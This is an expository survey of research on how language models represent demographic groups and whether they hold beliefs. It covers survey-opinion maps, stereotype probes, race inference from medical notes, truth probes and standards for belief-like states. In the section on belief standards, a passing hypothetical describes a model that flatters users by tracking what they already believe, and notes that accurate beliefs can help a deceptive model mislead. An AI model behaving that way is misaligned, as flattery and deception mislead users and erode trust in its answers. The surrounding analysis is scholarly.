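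3. Portrayal: text that the model writes describes young Democrats in some way. It is accurate if the description is true of them.

Something can stand in for a group without being about it. Suppose that 70 per cent of a group would answer yes to a question. A bag of 70 white balls and 30 black ones could stand in for the group on that question, although no ball is about anybody. Nobody has yet shown that a model needs beliefs to stand in for a group or to have states about one. The bag has no beliefs, and neither does a photograph that portrays people. The conditions in the last two sections for a state to be about something don't mention belief either.

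### Answering for a group and describing it

Much of the work on models and public opinion concerns models standing in for groups of people. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used public opinion polls to compare models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. For each multiple-choice question, they compared the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of each group's answers. Some prompts contained only the survey question, while others also described a group, for instance by telling the model to pretend to be a member.

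*Speak vs. Know* (2026) points out that without such a description, a model gives the same answers for every group. Those answers may be closer to one group's than to another's, but a coin toss also comes close to the answers of any evenly divided group without representing that group. The resemblance is also uneven. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) found that models matched the opinions of only a few countries well or too closely, and those of most countries too little. Prompting in the language of the original questionnaire brought the answers closer to that country's than existing steering methods did.

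Portrayal is harder to score, because a description can mislead through what it emphasises even if every word is true. A newspaper that always called female scientists kind and male scientists brilliant could mislead in this way. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, asked ChatGPT to list the characteristics that people associate with many social categories. They measured how favourable each list was about warmth and competence, and separately how much of the list was about each. Favourability explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in how much of a list was about warmth, and 6 per cent for competence. The lists for men and women, for example, did not differ significantly in how warm they were, but warmth took up more of the lists for women.

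Accuracy also depends on what the text is supposed to describe. Nicolas and Caliskan asked about cultural associations, so an accurate list matches what Americans associate with women, not what women are like. By that standard ChatGPT did moderately well, since the competence scores of its lists correlated at 0.50 with those of lists people wrote.

### Comparing distances between groups

Work on group associations inside models began with word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word a single list of numbers, learned from the words that tend to occur near it. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) adapted a psychological test of how readily people associate two ideas. For a word w, a set A of pleasant words and a set B of unpleasant ones, they computed

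s(w) = average of cos(w, a) − average of cos(w, b)

where cos measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Flowers scored higher than insects, and first names common among white Americans scored higher than names common among Black Americans. The test compares words only with other words, however. To find out whether a model has an accurate representation of a group, researchers also need facts about the group.

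Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, took those facts from the American Trends Panel, a series of surveys by the Pew Research Center. The method, which comes from neuroscience, measures how far apart groups are in their opinions and how far apart they are in the model, and then checks whether the two sets of distances have the same order. Here is how it would work for three groups, with invented numbers:

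| Pair | Survey distance | Rank | Model distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.3 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 3 | 0.4 | 2 |

The survey and the model agree that A and B are the closest pair but disagree about which of them is further from C. With d for the difference between a pair's two ranks and n for the number of pairs, the rank correlation is

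ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6(0 + 1 + 1) / (3 × 8) = 0.5

A perfect match would score 1 and a complete reversal −1. With three pairs, a score of 0.5 means little, because half of all possible orders score at least that much. Robbani had between 153 and 528 pairs for each comparison.

The groups were 169 "cells", each a combination of two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. For each pair of cells, Robbani averaged the distance between their answers over as many as 300 questions:

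survey distance(i, j) = average over q of W(p_i(q), p_j(q))

W is the Wasserstein distance, the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps they move. If 50 per cent of one group agree with a statement, 30 per cent are unsure and 20 per cent disagree, while in the other group 20 per cent agree, 30 per cent are unsure and 50 per cent disagree, then 30 per cent of the answers have to move two steps, so the distance is 0.6.

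For the model distances, Robbani gave Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, short descriptions of a survey respondent from each cell. The distance between two cells was

model distance(i, j) = 1 − cos(h_i, h_j)

where each h is an activation vector from the last token of the description. Robbani computed these distances at 1,089 places in the network, including all 1,024 of its attention heads.

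### A map of American opinion

Searching so many places creates a problem, because the best of 1,024 heads will look good by luck. When Robbani shuffled the survey data, the best head still reached correlations whose 95th percentile lay between 0.34 and 0.46. Robbani therefore chose heads using three wordings of the description and scored them on a fourth, or chose them using half of the cells and scored them on the other half. The corrected results were:

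| Attributes that define the cells | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 |

Race with religion was the weakest by nearly every measure. It also depended heavily on wording, since its best head scored 0.45 with one description and 0.16 with another. One head in layer 11 had a significant correlation for all six kinds of cell, but Robbani picked it because it kept appearing among the best heads, so its result isn't entirely independent confirmation. A different head showed a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B-Base, a model from another developer, where race with religion was again weakest and the corrected result was not significant.

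A good match is evidence that the model's states reflect which groups think alike, but a researcher would need other evidence to show that they reflect what any group thinks. This is because all the survey distances would stay the same if every group reversed its answer to every question, so that those who strongly agreed now strongly disagreed.

### Swapping the respondent's identity

The model might not use such a map, just as the toy network in the last section didn't use its spare copy, even though a probe could read it. To find out, Robbani asked the model survey questions and replaced the whole identity in the prompt, for instance turning a young Democrat into an older Republican. On average, the swap brought the model's answers closer to the new group's real answers by only about 0.004, which is under 2 per cent of the typical error of 0.37. In one example, the real gap between people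 aged 18 to 29 and those aged 50 to 64 was 11 percentage points, but the model's answers moved by only 1.7. The small changes often weren't in the right direction either. In two of the three kinds of cell that Robbani checked, the model's answers for a group were about as likely to be closer to another group's real answers as to its own. A version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions did little better, at 3.9 per cent of the error.

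Robbani also copied activations from one group's prompt into another's. Copying only the best all-round head never moved the answers significantly towards the group it came from, and for race with religion it moved them the wrong way. Copying all 32 heads in layer 11 did move the answers towards that group for race and ideology, with about 42 per cent of the effect of changing the whole identity. This was the only result that remained significant after correction for the number of tests, even though the map for race and ideology was among the worst. For education and income, where the map was among the best, no layer had a reliable effect.

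These experiments can't establish that the model has a good map but doesn't use it. Each one changed a single layer, so the same information might have reached the output through other layers. There were only 12 pairs of groups for each kind of cell. And since swapping the entire identity hardly changed the answers, any smaller change could have had very little effect. The swaps are better evidence. Whatever information the model has about these groups, hardly any of it affects the answers in this format, in which Robbani read off the probabilities of the letters A to F. Robbani didn't test free text, where the model might differentiate more between groups. The map also got worse for five of the six kinds of cell when a survey question followed the description.

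The study is a single-author preprint, and its copying experiments used only Mistral-7B. All the survey data come from one organisation in one country, and the study covers only six of the 66 possible combinations of attributes. The finding that use doesn't track accuracy rests on a comparison of six cases, so further work could easily change it.

### Better answers from inside the model

A model could also contain information about opinions that doesn't appear in its output. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (2026), Jahanparast, Hong and Chang probed models for the opinions of 22 demographic groups. The distributions they read from internal activations matched people's real answers 52 to 66 per cent better than the models' own answers did. This improvement was comparable to that from fine-tuning, but took nearly a three-hundredth of the computation. The information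 appeared in the middle layers, and the researchers traced its loss to the final step, which converts activations into scores for tokens.

Robbani found a smaller gain of the same kind. A probe on the layer-11 head came 21 to 31 per cent closer to the survey results than the model's answers. But Robbani added a comparison that changes how one should read the result. It was a prediction that ignored the group completely and gave everyone the average real answers of the other groups to the same question. For age and party, the errors were as follows:

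| Prediction | Distance from the real answers |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 0.300 |
| The best probe | 0.211 |
| The average of the other groups | 0.133 |

The average does better because answers usually vary much less between groups than between questions. If most Americans in every group favour a policy, a probe can improve a lot by learning that the policy is popular, without learning which groups favour it more. When Robbani tested this by ranking the groups on each question, the probes did no better than the model's own answers. The model's rankings had correlations of 0.06 to 0.11 with the true rankings, and those from a probe of the whole layer had correlations of 0.02 to 0.07. Even with the noise in the survey data, a correlation of at least 0.81 was possible.

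This is consistent with the map, because the map averages over hundreds of questions. Someone may know that Lisbon's weather is more like Porto's than Oslo's and still not know whether Lisbon or Porto will be warmer on Tuesday.

Part of the improvement that Jahanparast, Hong and Chang report may therefore come from knowledge about the questions rather than the groups. Their steering experiments give more direct evidence about groups. The researchers found features of attention heads that responded selectively to particular groups, and changing these features moved the models' answers toward or away from a group's answers. So information about a group can affect the output when an experimenter strengthens that information. Robbani's swaps suggest that such information may have little effect in ordinary prompts, at least in one model.

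### Race, expertise and stereotypes

Other studies from 2026 are about how a model handles a particular person's group membership. Medical notes sometimes state a patient's race and sometimes only hint at it, for example by saying that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) gave three models sentences with only such hints and asked whether the patient was White, Black or Asian. Llama-3.1-8B classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen2.5-7B made the same mistake only 27 times. Mistral-7B's most common mistake was classifying White patients as Black, which it did 16 times.

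To find a cause, the researchers trained probes to recognise each race and looked for neurons in the last four layers whose output pointed the same way as a probe. They kept the neurons that made words for the group, such as "Asian" or "Chinese", more likely. Then they reversed the effect of the neurons associated with the wrong answer and made it five times as strong. On the patients that each model had misclassified in its usual way, Qwen then gave the right answer every time, Llama in about 80 per cent of cases and Mistral in 75 per cent. When the reversed effect was made 20 times as strong, Qwen gave none of the permitted answers in 63 per cent of cases.

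This shows that the neurons can affect the answer, but it is weaker evidence about what they represent. If researchers select neurons because they promote the word "Asian" and then reverse them, the model should say "Asian" less often whatever the neurons represent. That leaves two options, one of which is correct. Hu and colleagues did not examine whether the same neurons affect a diagnosis or a recommended treatment, which would be a better test.

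A model might also judge how competent its user is. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such a judgement using sentences from self-described experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and novices. They subtracted the average activations for the novices from those for the experts, and used the resulting vector e to score new prompts:

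expertise score = (h · e) / ‖e‖

where ‖e‖ is the length of e. Adding e to the activations made the models' answers more complex, as one would expect if the models were now addressing an expert. It also affected a different task, in which the models decided whether to hire each of 111 candidates for an IT job. The percentages they accepted were:

| Model | Subtracting e | No change | Adding e |
|---|---|---|---|
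| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |

They then added phrases like "I'm a woman" to questions about work. This changed some scores. For example, Gemma-2-2B gave Hispanic and Asian users lower scores than White and Black users. Fuentes and Mueller argue that models can be biased internally even when their behaviour looks fair. The evidence for this is mixed. Next to their main chart, they report no significant differences by gender or race, although they do report some within particular occupations. Income affected the internal scores, but it also affected the complexity of the answers, so it isn't a case of hidden bias. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, which makes it doubtful that e measures the basis on which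 that model selects candidates.

The steering results show that large changes along e affect decisions, but the differences between groups are much smaller. Testing whether those differences ever affect decisions would require changes of the size that a phrase like "I'm a woman" produces.

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin et al., 2026) examines passages that contradict a stereotype. In one, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a cab by phone, and the grandson is struggling with the app. When asked who was uncomfortable with the phone, Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose the grandson in English, Spanish and Turkish but chose the grandfather in Dutch.

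They trained probes to distinguish passages followed by the right answer from the same passages followed by the stereotyped answer. The probes' scores peaked at 0.85 to 0.90 in the middle layers of three models, where guessing would score about 0.5. Probes trained on random labels stayed at about 0.5. But in every pair the passage ruled out the stereotyped answer, so the probes could have been detecting a contradiction rather than a stereotype. The final layer had the largest estimated influence on the answer, and it came after the probes' best layer by 36 to 53 per cent of the network's depth. This gap is not very surprising, because everything that affects the answer has to pass through the final layer.

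More direct evidence comes from removing parts of the representation. In one experiment, researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation vector down into "features" from a large learned set. They selected features whose activity differed between stereotyped and other answers, removed them one at a time, and measured stereotyping on a separate set of tests. In the set of features with the strongest average effect, removal lowered measured bias in 62.5 per cent of tests, but only 9.6 per cent of all tests showed a significant reduction. Some removals increased measured bias; for disability, removing features from Llama raised it by 0.28 on average. A feature that responds to a stereotype may therefore help the model to resist it, and one can't tell from the feature's label whether it does.

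### The people, the word or the texts

Even if a model uses a state that tracks a group, the state could be about the people in the group, the word for them, or what texts say about them. Similarly, a state that tracks whales could be about whales, the word "whale", or sea stories. Researchers can test whether the state is about the word by changing how they refer to the group.

Robbani's descriptions differed only in words such as "Democrat", "Hindu" and "30–49", so the map might have reflected only similarities between words. Distances from a small, separate text-similarity model did correlate with the survey's, at 0.21 to 0.64. After Robbani removed this contribution statistically, the layer-11 head's correlations with the survey were still 0.35 to 0.59 for five kinds of cell. The correlation for education and income fell most, from 0.67 to 0.35, probably because words for levels of education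 and income already come in an order. For race with religion, the remaining correlation was 0.23 and not significant. Similar wording therefore probably does not explain most of the map, though a better measure of similarity might explain more of it.

A stronger test omits the group's name. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) studies whether models infer a user's group from cues such as names and occupations. If the same state appeared whether a person gave a label or only a cue, it would be hard to argue that the state was about the label. Hu and colleagues found only partial overlap between the neurons they identified using explicit labels, which promoted words like "Asian", and those they identified using hints, which promoted words like "Vietnam" and "Moscow".

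Changing the language is another way to remove the word. Tumurchuluun and colleagues counted a feature as independent of language if removing it had a similar effect in English, Spanish and Dutch. Depending on the set, 6 to 18 per cent of features met this test. These features are the best candidates for representing something other than an English word.

The medical notes also show how a probe's label can mislead. For White patients, hints led to neurons associated with Russia, because Russian was the most common language among the White patients in the sample. A researcher who knew only that the probe identified White patients might think it had found the model's representation of White people, when it had mostly found a representation of Russians.

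Separating what a group is like from what texts say about it is harder, because the two usually agree. Newspapers report polls, and members of most groups write some of the texts themselves. Cases where a group's reputation is wrong are therefore the informative ones. Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood (2018) found that Americans thought, on average, that 38 per cent of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when the true figure was about 2 per cent. Researchers could ask people to guess how each group would answer Pew's questions, compute a second set of distances from the guesses, and check whether a model's distances are closer to these or to the distances computed from the real answers.

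A match with the guesses would still have two possible explanations. The state might be about the group's reputation and be accurate, or it might be about the group and share the public's mistake. As with the capital of Australia, which explanation is right depends on what the model uses the state for. If it uses the state to simulate Republicans' answers, changing the state to match the survey should make the simulated answers more accurate. If it uses the state to predict what columnists write about Republicans, the same change should make those predictions worse. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on groups, and Robbani's swaps suggest that a model like Mistral-7B would be a poor first choice, because the state has so little effect on its answers.

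### Bias without prejudice

People who object to calling a language model biased sometimes argue that bias is prejudice, that prejudice is a state of mind, and that a model has no mind. Whether this is right depends on what "bias" means. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, defines it for anything that turns an input a into an output o:

bias = 1 / D(P(o | a) ‖ P(o))

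D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. P(o) describes what the system tends to do before it takes the input into account. A system is therefore more biased when its input has less effect on what it does, and a system that ignores its input has infinite bias. Bias in this sense can be harmless, and Resnik notes that it is essential to learning.

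For harmful bias, he compares what the system does with what it would do if its representation of the input left out any information that it would be wrong to use, such as a job applicant's race. Suppose that a model accepts an applicant 60 per cent of the time, but would accept them 50 per cent of the time without information about race. Then

D = 0.6 log₂(0.6 / 0.5) + 0.4 log₂(0.4 / 0.5) ≈ 0.03 bits

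Resnik's formula takes the inverse of the divergence here too. This must be a slip, because a model that made no use of race would then have infinite harmful bias. The divergence itself fits what he describes.

The same behaviour can count as bias under one definition and not under the other. Mistral-7B's survey answers hardly change with the respondent's identity. This counts towards bias under the general definition, and it is certainly a fault in a model that is supposed to simulate different groups. But a model that ignored race in hiring would be doing what most people want, and it would have no harmful bias of that kind. Neither definition mentions beliefs, feelings or attitudes.

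On most accounts, prejudice involves an attitude. In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport called ethnic prejudice "an antipathy based upon a faulty and inflexible generalization". The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) describes prejudices as judgements that resist counter-evidence because the person is emotionally invested in them. Nicolas and Caliskan treat stereotypes as beliefs about the members of a category, and measure attitude or prejudice by how positively someone rates the category. They collect the same ratings from language models. But a person's low rating is evidence of prejudice because we already know that people have attitudes, whereas a model could give the same rating because it has learned how people rate the group.

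Discrimination can occur without prejudice. A minimum height for police officers excludes more women than men, whatever the people who set it felt about women, and the rule itself has no feelings. Biased language models may be more like prejudiced people than a height rule is, since they may have learned something about the group and use it. Still, someone can use a generalisation about a group without disliking the group. In Resnik's example, a guest at a party assumes that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. The guest may like both women and nurses, and the assumption may even be statistically accurate, but Resnik says that it would be inappropriate.

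He also argues that harmful bias is unavoidable in language models as they are now designed. Pretraining rewards a model for learning both that nurses work in healthcare and that "nurse" often occurs with "she", and it has no way to mark the first as part of the word's meaning and the second as a product of society. This is a good argument that pretrained models will contain such associations, but it doesn't show that they must act on them. Hu and colleagues distinguish between having information about race and applying it where it is irrelevant. Models also need to know about stereotypes to understand some texts. Without knowing the stereotype about nurses, for example, a model would have trouble following a novel about a male nurse whose patients keep mistaking him for a doctor.

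Resnik would reply that polite behaviour is poor evidence about a model's underlying biases. He cites work by Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in which models described African Americans in flattering terms when asked directly but were biased against text written in their dialect. If a person did this, we might suspect them of hiding a dislike behind insincere praise. In a model, fine-tuning could have changed the direct descriptions but not the associations with dialect, and the model need not have any attitude to hide.

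Some philosophers think that prejudice needs no hostility. Endre Begby (2021) treats it as a kind of stereotyped belief, which people can reasonably come to hold if they live among others who hold it. On this view, a model could be prejudiced without feeling anything, but it would need to have beliefs. None of the studies of groups shows that a model has beliefs, because a state can track a group and affect an answer without functioning as a belief. Testing for harmful bias doesn't require settling whether models have beliefs. For example, a hospital can change a patient's race in a medical note and check whether the model recommends a different treatment. Worse treatment harms patients whether or not the model has any attitude towards them.

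## What belief requires, and the search for beliefs inside the model

To believe that a bridge is closed is to take it to be true that it is closed. A driver who believes this takes another road, tells a passenger why, and allows more time for the journey. The driver changes their mind if they see cars coming off the bridge. A driver who merely imagines that the bridge is closed has a state with the same content, but would keep to the usual road and could go on imagining the closure no matter what crossed the bridge.

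A language model could likewise have a state that represents the bridge as closed without believing that it is. The state might occur whenever anyone in a text, even a liar, says the bridge is closed. To find a belief, researchers have to look for signs that the model takes the content to be true, uses it in different tasks and revises it in response to evidence. Philosophers disagree about which of these is essential, and about whether a belief has to correspond to anything inside the believer.

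### Three accounts of believing

According to the representational account, which Jerry Fodor defended in *Psychosemantics* (1987), a person who believes that the bridge is closed stands in a particular relation to an inner representation with that content. Philosophers often picture the relation as keeping the representation in a "belief box", with a separate box for desires. Fodor also thought these representations have reusable parts, as sentences do. This would explain why anyone who can think that Anna loves Tom can also think that Tom loves Anna.

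To confirm the account in a language model, researchers would need to find both a representation of the whole claim, not just its topics, and something that marks the claim as one the model accepts. A truth probe could find only the second.

Functional-role accounts define a belief by what typically causes it and what it causes in combination with other states. Seeing a barrier across a bridge causes the belief that the bridge is closed, and that belief, together with a desire to get to work, causes a detour. Fodor also explained being in the belief box by its causes and effects, but a functionalist doesn't need the representation to have parts, as a sentence does, or to be in one place. The relevant evidence in a model would come from interventions that change a state and produce the effects a change of belief should have. It is harder to say what plays the role of desire in a model, and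 without a desire a belief doesn't lead to any particular action.

On Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, to believe that there is beer in the fridge is to fit a certain stereotype well enough. Someone who fits it tends to go to the fridge when they want a beer, to say yes when asked if there is any, and to feel surprised if the fridge is empty. They also tend to conclude that there is beer near Jennifer when they learn that she is in the kitchen. Schwitzgebel calls his position superficialism, because belief depends on the pattern of actions and reactions, not on what underlies it. In one of his examples, a man has read that a bridge on his way to work is closed, and would tell you so, but he keeps driving towards it out of habit. On this account, he partly fits the stereotype for believing that the bridge is closed, and there is no further fact about whether he really believes it.

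Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, objects that the representational account assumes too much about how minds are built. One problem he raises is how to identify the representation that causes a particular action. A person might go to the fridge because of a representation that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer in the kitchen, or that Jennifer bought some yesterday. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject his attempt to revive the dispositional account. Representationalists can also reply that the pattern of dispositions needs explaining. A single stored representation would explain why the same person goes to the fridge, answers yes when asked whether there is beer, and draws the conclusion about Jennifer.

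For a dispositionalist, the evidence about a language model is how it answers and acts across many situations, and a probe matters only if it helps to predict this. Interpretationism also looks to behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein chose to look inside for practical reasons. Economists can find out whether a person thinks P more likely than Q by offering a dollar if P or a dollar if Q. They can also reward an honest forecast by paying

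1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true, and 1 − x² if it is false

where x is the probability that the person announces. Someone who wants to maximise their expected winnings should announce the probability they really assign. A language model can't receive the money, and it's unclear that it would care about it. On the other hand, researchers can read all of its activations, change any of them, and start again from exactly the same state. Models that write and run programs now offer more behaviour to study than the text predictors that Herrmann and Levinstein had in mind, but this doesn't remove the advantage of access to the inside.

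### Four standards for a belief-like state

According to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, researchers should look for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, perhaps with some degree of confidence, and that the model uses with other information to work out what to write. A state can meet one of the paper's four standards (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) and fail another.

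To test accuracy, researchers decode the state for claims that have settled answers and that the model should know, and count how often it is right. People can have false beliefs, but Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because, if beliefs explain why a model succeeds at so many tasks, most of the relevant ones should be true. They compare this with interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts by assuming that the speaker is right about simple matters, such as whether it is raining, before moving on to harder ones, such as monetary policy. They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training data, but nobody knows what it would be reasonable to conclude from most of the internet.

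A state could pass this test on plain sentences without being coherent. Poulis and colleagues' probes found such a state in the early layers of Llama. It got negated sentences backwards, so it would mark both a true sentence and its negation as true.

If p(A) is the degree of belief in a claim, coherence requires that

p(A) + p(not A) = 1

A model's degrees of belief in a statement and its negation should add up to 1. A state that gave 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.3 to its negation would fail this test, because the sum is 1.2. Researchers can run the test without knowing whether the statement is true. A model has no way of knowing whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but its degrees of belief that the number is even and that it isn't should still add up to 1.

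The formula is easy to satisfy, though. If all the scores in a coherent state are reversed, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, the scores for each claim and its negation still sum to 1. But the reversed state can score "A and B" higher than A alone, which is incoherent because "A and B" can't be more likely than A. For example, if the original gave 0.9 to A and 0.8 to B, it gave at most 0.8 to "A and B", so the reversed state gives 0.1 to A and at least 0.2 to "A and B". Herrmann and Levinstein therefore also require coherence across combinations of sentences. They also require that rewording make no difference, so that "The cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same score as "The dog is to the left of the cup".

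A state can be fully coherent and still be wrong about the world. For example, one that tracked what would have been true if Napoleon had won at Waterloo could be coherent, but it would fail a test of accuracy on nineteenth-century history.

Uniformity is the requirement that one method of decoding work for different subjects. Researchers can test for it by training a probe on statements about cities and trying it on arithmetic. A model might represent truth along one direction for cities and an unrelated direction for numbers. Each representation could be accurate and coherent, but the two would not be uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this standard is partly for researchers' convenience, and that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense. Uniformity is the least persuasive of the four as a requirement on belief, since a person whose brain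 stored beliefs about arithmetic and geography differently would still have beliefs about both. But without it, researchers can't use a probe to discover what a model believes about a subject where they don't already know the answer.

A mark that no later layer reads could meet all three of these standards without being used, like the spare copy in the toy network for singular and plural nouns. Testing for use requires an intervention. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a customer wants to save money and asks whether to buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. If researchers push the model's state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards false, the model should recommend the $75 one "because it is cheaper". This would be better evidence of use than a changed answer to "Is 75 bigger than 50?", because the customer never asked that question.

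A state can pass this test without being accurate. For example, a model that flatters people might have a state that represents what the user already thinks. This state would influence the model's answers but be wrong whenever the user was. It is also hard to specify in general how a belief should influence the output. More accurate beliefs help an honest model tell the truth, but they also help a deceptive model mislead. Researchers can't predict how correcting a belief will change the output unless they know what the model is trying to do, or at least what task it is performing.

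### Truth probes and the word "not"

These standards were partly a response to the failures of earlier truth probes. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They trained small neural networks as probes on activations from Facebook's OPT-6.7B, using five of the subjects for training and the sixth for testing. The probes did well on the new subject, which looks like evidence of uniformity.

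Burns and colleagues (2022) had tried to do without labels. Their method takes a statement and its negation and trains a probe to give them scores p⁺ and p⁻ that make this loss small:

loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the coherence formula. The second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The loss does not depend on which of the two statements is true, so the hope was that truth would be the property in the activations that best fits this pattern. The probe's accuracy was often above 80 per cent.

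Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both methods on simple new cases in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, and both did badly. Azaria and Mitchell had used statements without negations. In the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, probes of their kind scored over 80 per cent on a set of common facts, but only 40 to 60 per cent on the negated versions, even when some of the training sentences were negated. The unlabelled method's linear probes reached a very low loss, between 0.002 and 0.004, but were only 53 to 56 per cent accurate. These probes can't score below 50 per cent, because their training doesn't specify which side is "true" and researchers may swap the two labels. The low loss means the probes had found something nearly coherent, but their accuracy shows that it had almost nothing to do with truth.

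The scores also don't measure the model's confidence. Suppose the model's confidence in a statement is 0.6. A probe that output 0.6 and 0.4 would have a loss of 0.4², or 0.16, while one that output 0.99 and 0.01 would have a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the scores towards 0 and 1 however confident the model is.

Adding negations to the training data deals with one failure, but Levinstein and Herrmann expected others because researchers can label only claims whose truth is settled. On those claims, a probe could do well by tracking what is true, what is both true and easy to verify online, or what most Westerners believe. Researchers often can't confidently label the claims that would distinguish these possibilities, such as that most people don't benefit from multivitamins. This is a strong objection to identifying beliefs by accuracy alone. Checking for coherence as well doesn't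 help much, since what most Westerners believe may be about as coherent as what is true. Levinstein and Herrmann still consider it largely an empirical question whether models have beliefs.

Marks and Tegmark responded to the negation problem by including negated statements and testing their directions with interventions, but they still found that the truth direction could differ between plain and negated statements about cities. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) used a wider range of training data. It compared probes trained on 4, 8 and 12 datasets, and found that probes consistently worked better on the outputs of attention heads than on the activations of whole layers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that identified unambiguous truths and lies with 94 per cent accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and concludes that the model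 determines the truth of a statement in its early to middle layers. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because the accuracy shows only that the information is available at that layer. Truth and common opinion also tend to agree on unambiguous statements, so the classifier may be detecting common opinion.

### All four standards together

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four standards. They trained linear probes, with controls, on layer activations and on the outputs of single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the models' behavior, which is evidence of use. To measure coherence, they adjusted the probes' scores to serve as probabilities and tested them across datasets, where the models did only moderately well. For uniformity, they found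 truth directions that were consistent across subjects when the probes were trained on diverse data. The most encouraging results came from individual heads.

A probe trained on many subjects might find one mark that the model uses for all of them, or it might add up several marks that each work for one subject. Either way, the probe would appear to meet the uniformity condition. An intervention could distinguish the two cases, because removing a mark used only for cities would leave the model's answers about arithmetic unchanged.

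Heads did better than layers, which agrees with the finding about the truthfulness hyperplane. This may be because all the heads add their results to the same list of numbers, so a layer's activations mix the information about truth with everything else. But a model has many more heads than layers, and the best of a thousand heads can look good partly by luck, as the search for a map of American opinion showed.

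Mendozza and Søgaard say that their results support attributing propositional attitudes to language models on some philosophical accounts of belief, including minimal functionalism. This qualification is reasonable because the accounts require different evidence. A functionalist who asks only for states that are sensitive to truth and guide behaviour can accept the results. Fodor would also ask what represents the claim itself, beyond a mark of its truth. A dispositionalist would ask how the models behave when no probes are in use.

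Moderate coherence doesn't rule out belief, because people are incoherent too, but it makes a model's beliefs harder to specify. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) found that consistency did not improve with size alone, but did improve with further training on code and mathematics. The same training produced more logical failures, so a model can become more consistent in its beliefs while reasoning worse with them.

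### Beliefs under pressure from other beliefs

The four standards apply to a model at one time, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how its beliefs should change. The usual rule for a rational agent is conditionalisation. If P₀ gives the agent's degrees of belief before it learns the evidence E, then afterwards

P₁(A) = P₀(A | E)

which means that the new belief in A should equal the old belief in A on the supposition of E. Language models follow the rule some of the time. According to *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, some ways of giving a model evidence led to nearly ideal updates, while others led it to use a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often produced better results on the task. The researchers take this to mean that the models' probabilities were wrong to begin with, so that updating them correctly didn't help.

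In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) ask how well a belief holds up alongside the model's other beliefs. Suppose a model is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also considers it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile, which its confidence alone wouldn't show. The idea comes from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who holds that a real belief should stay probable when one supposes anything else the believer doesn't reject.

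Dies and colleagues measured this in three steps:

1. A probe sorts statements into those the model believes, those it disbelieves, and those on which it suspends judgement. The third kind includes statements about invented cities. The lowest score for "true" among the believed statements becomes the threshold t.
2. For a believed statement P and each statement x that the model doesn't disbelieve, a probe reads the model's activations for the sentence "Given x, P" and estimates how probable P is on that condition.
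3. The stability of P is the proportion of these conditions under which P stays above the threshold:

γ(P) = (number of x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of x)

If t is 0.5 and four conditions give 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.45, then γ is 0.75, because three of the four values exceed t. In 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for what medicines treat and 0.74 for the meanings of words. A model's confidence in a statement explained a median of 39 to 47 per cent of the variation in the statement's stability, depending on the subject. The same statements tended to be unusually fragile in different models, though this may partly reflect the statements themselves and the shared method.

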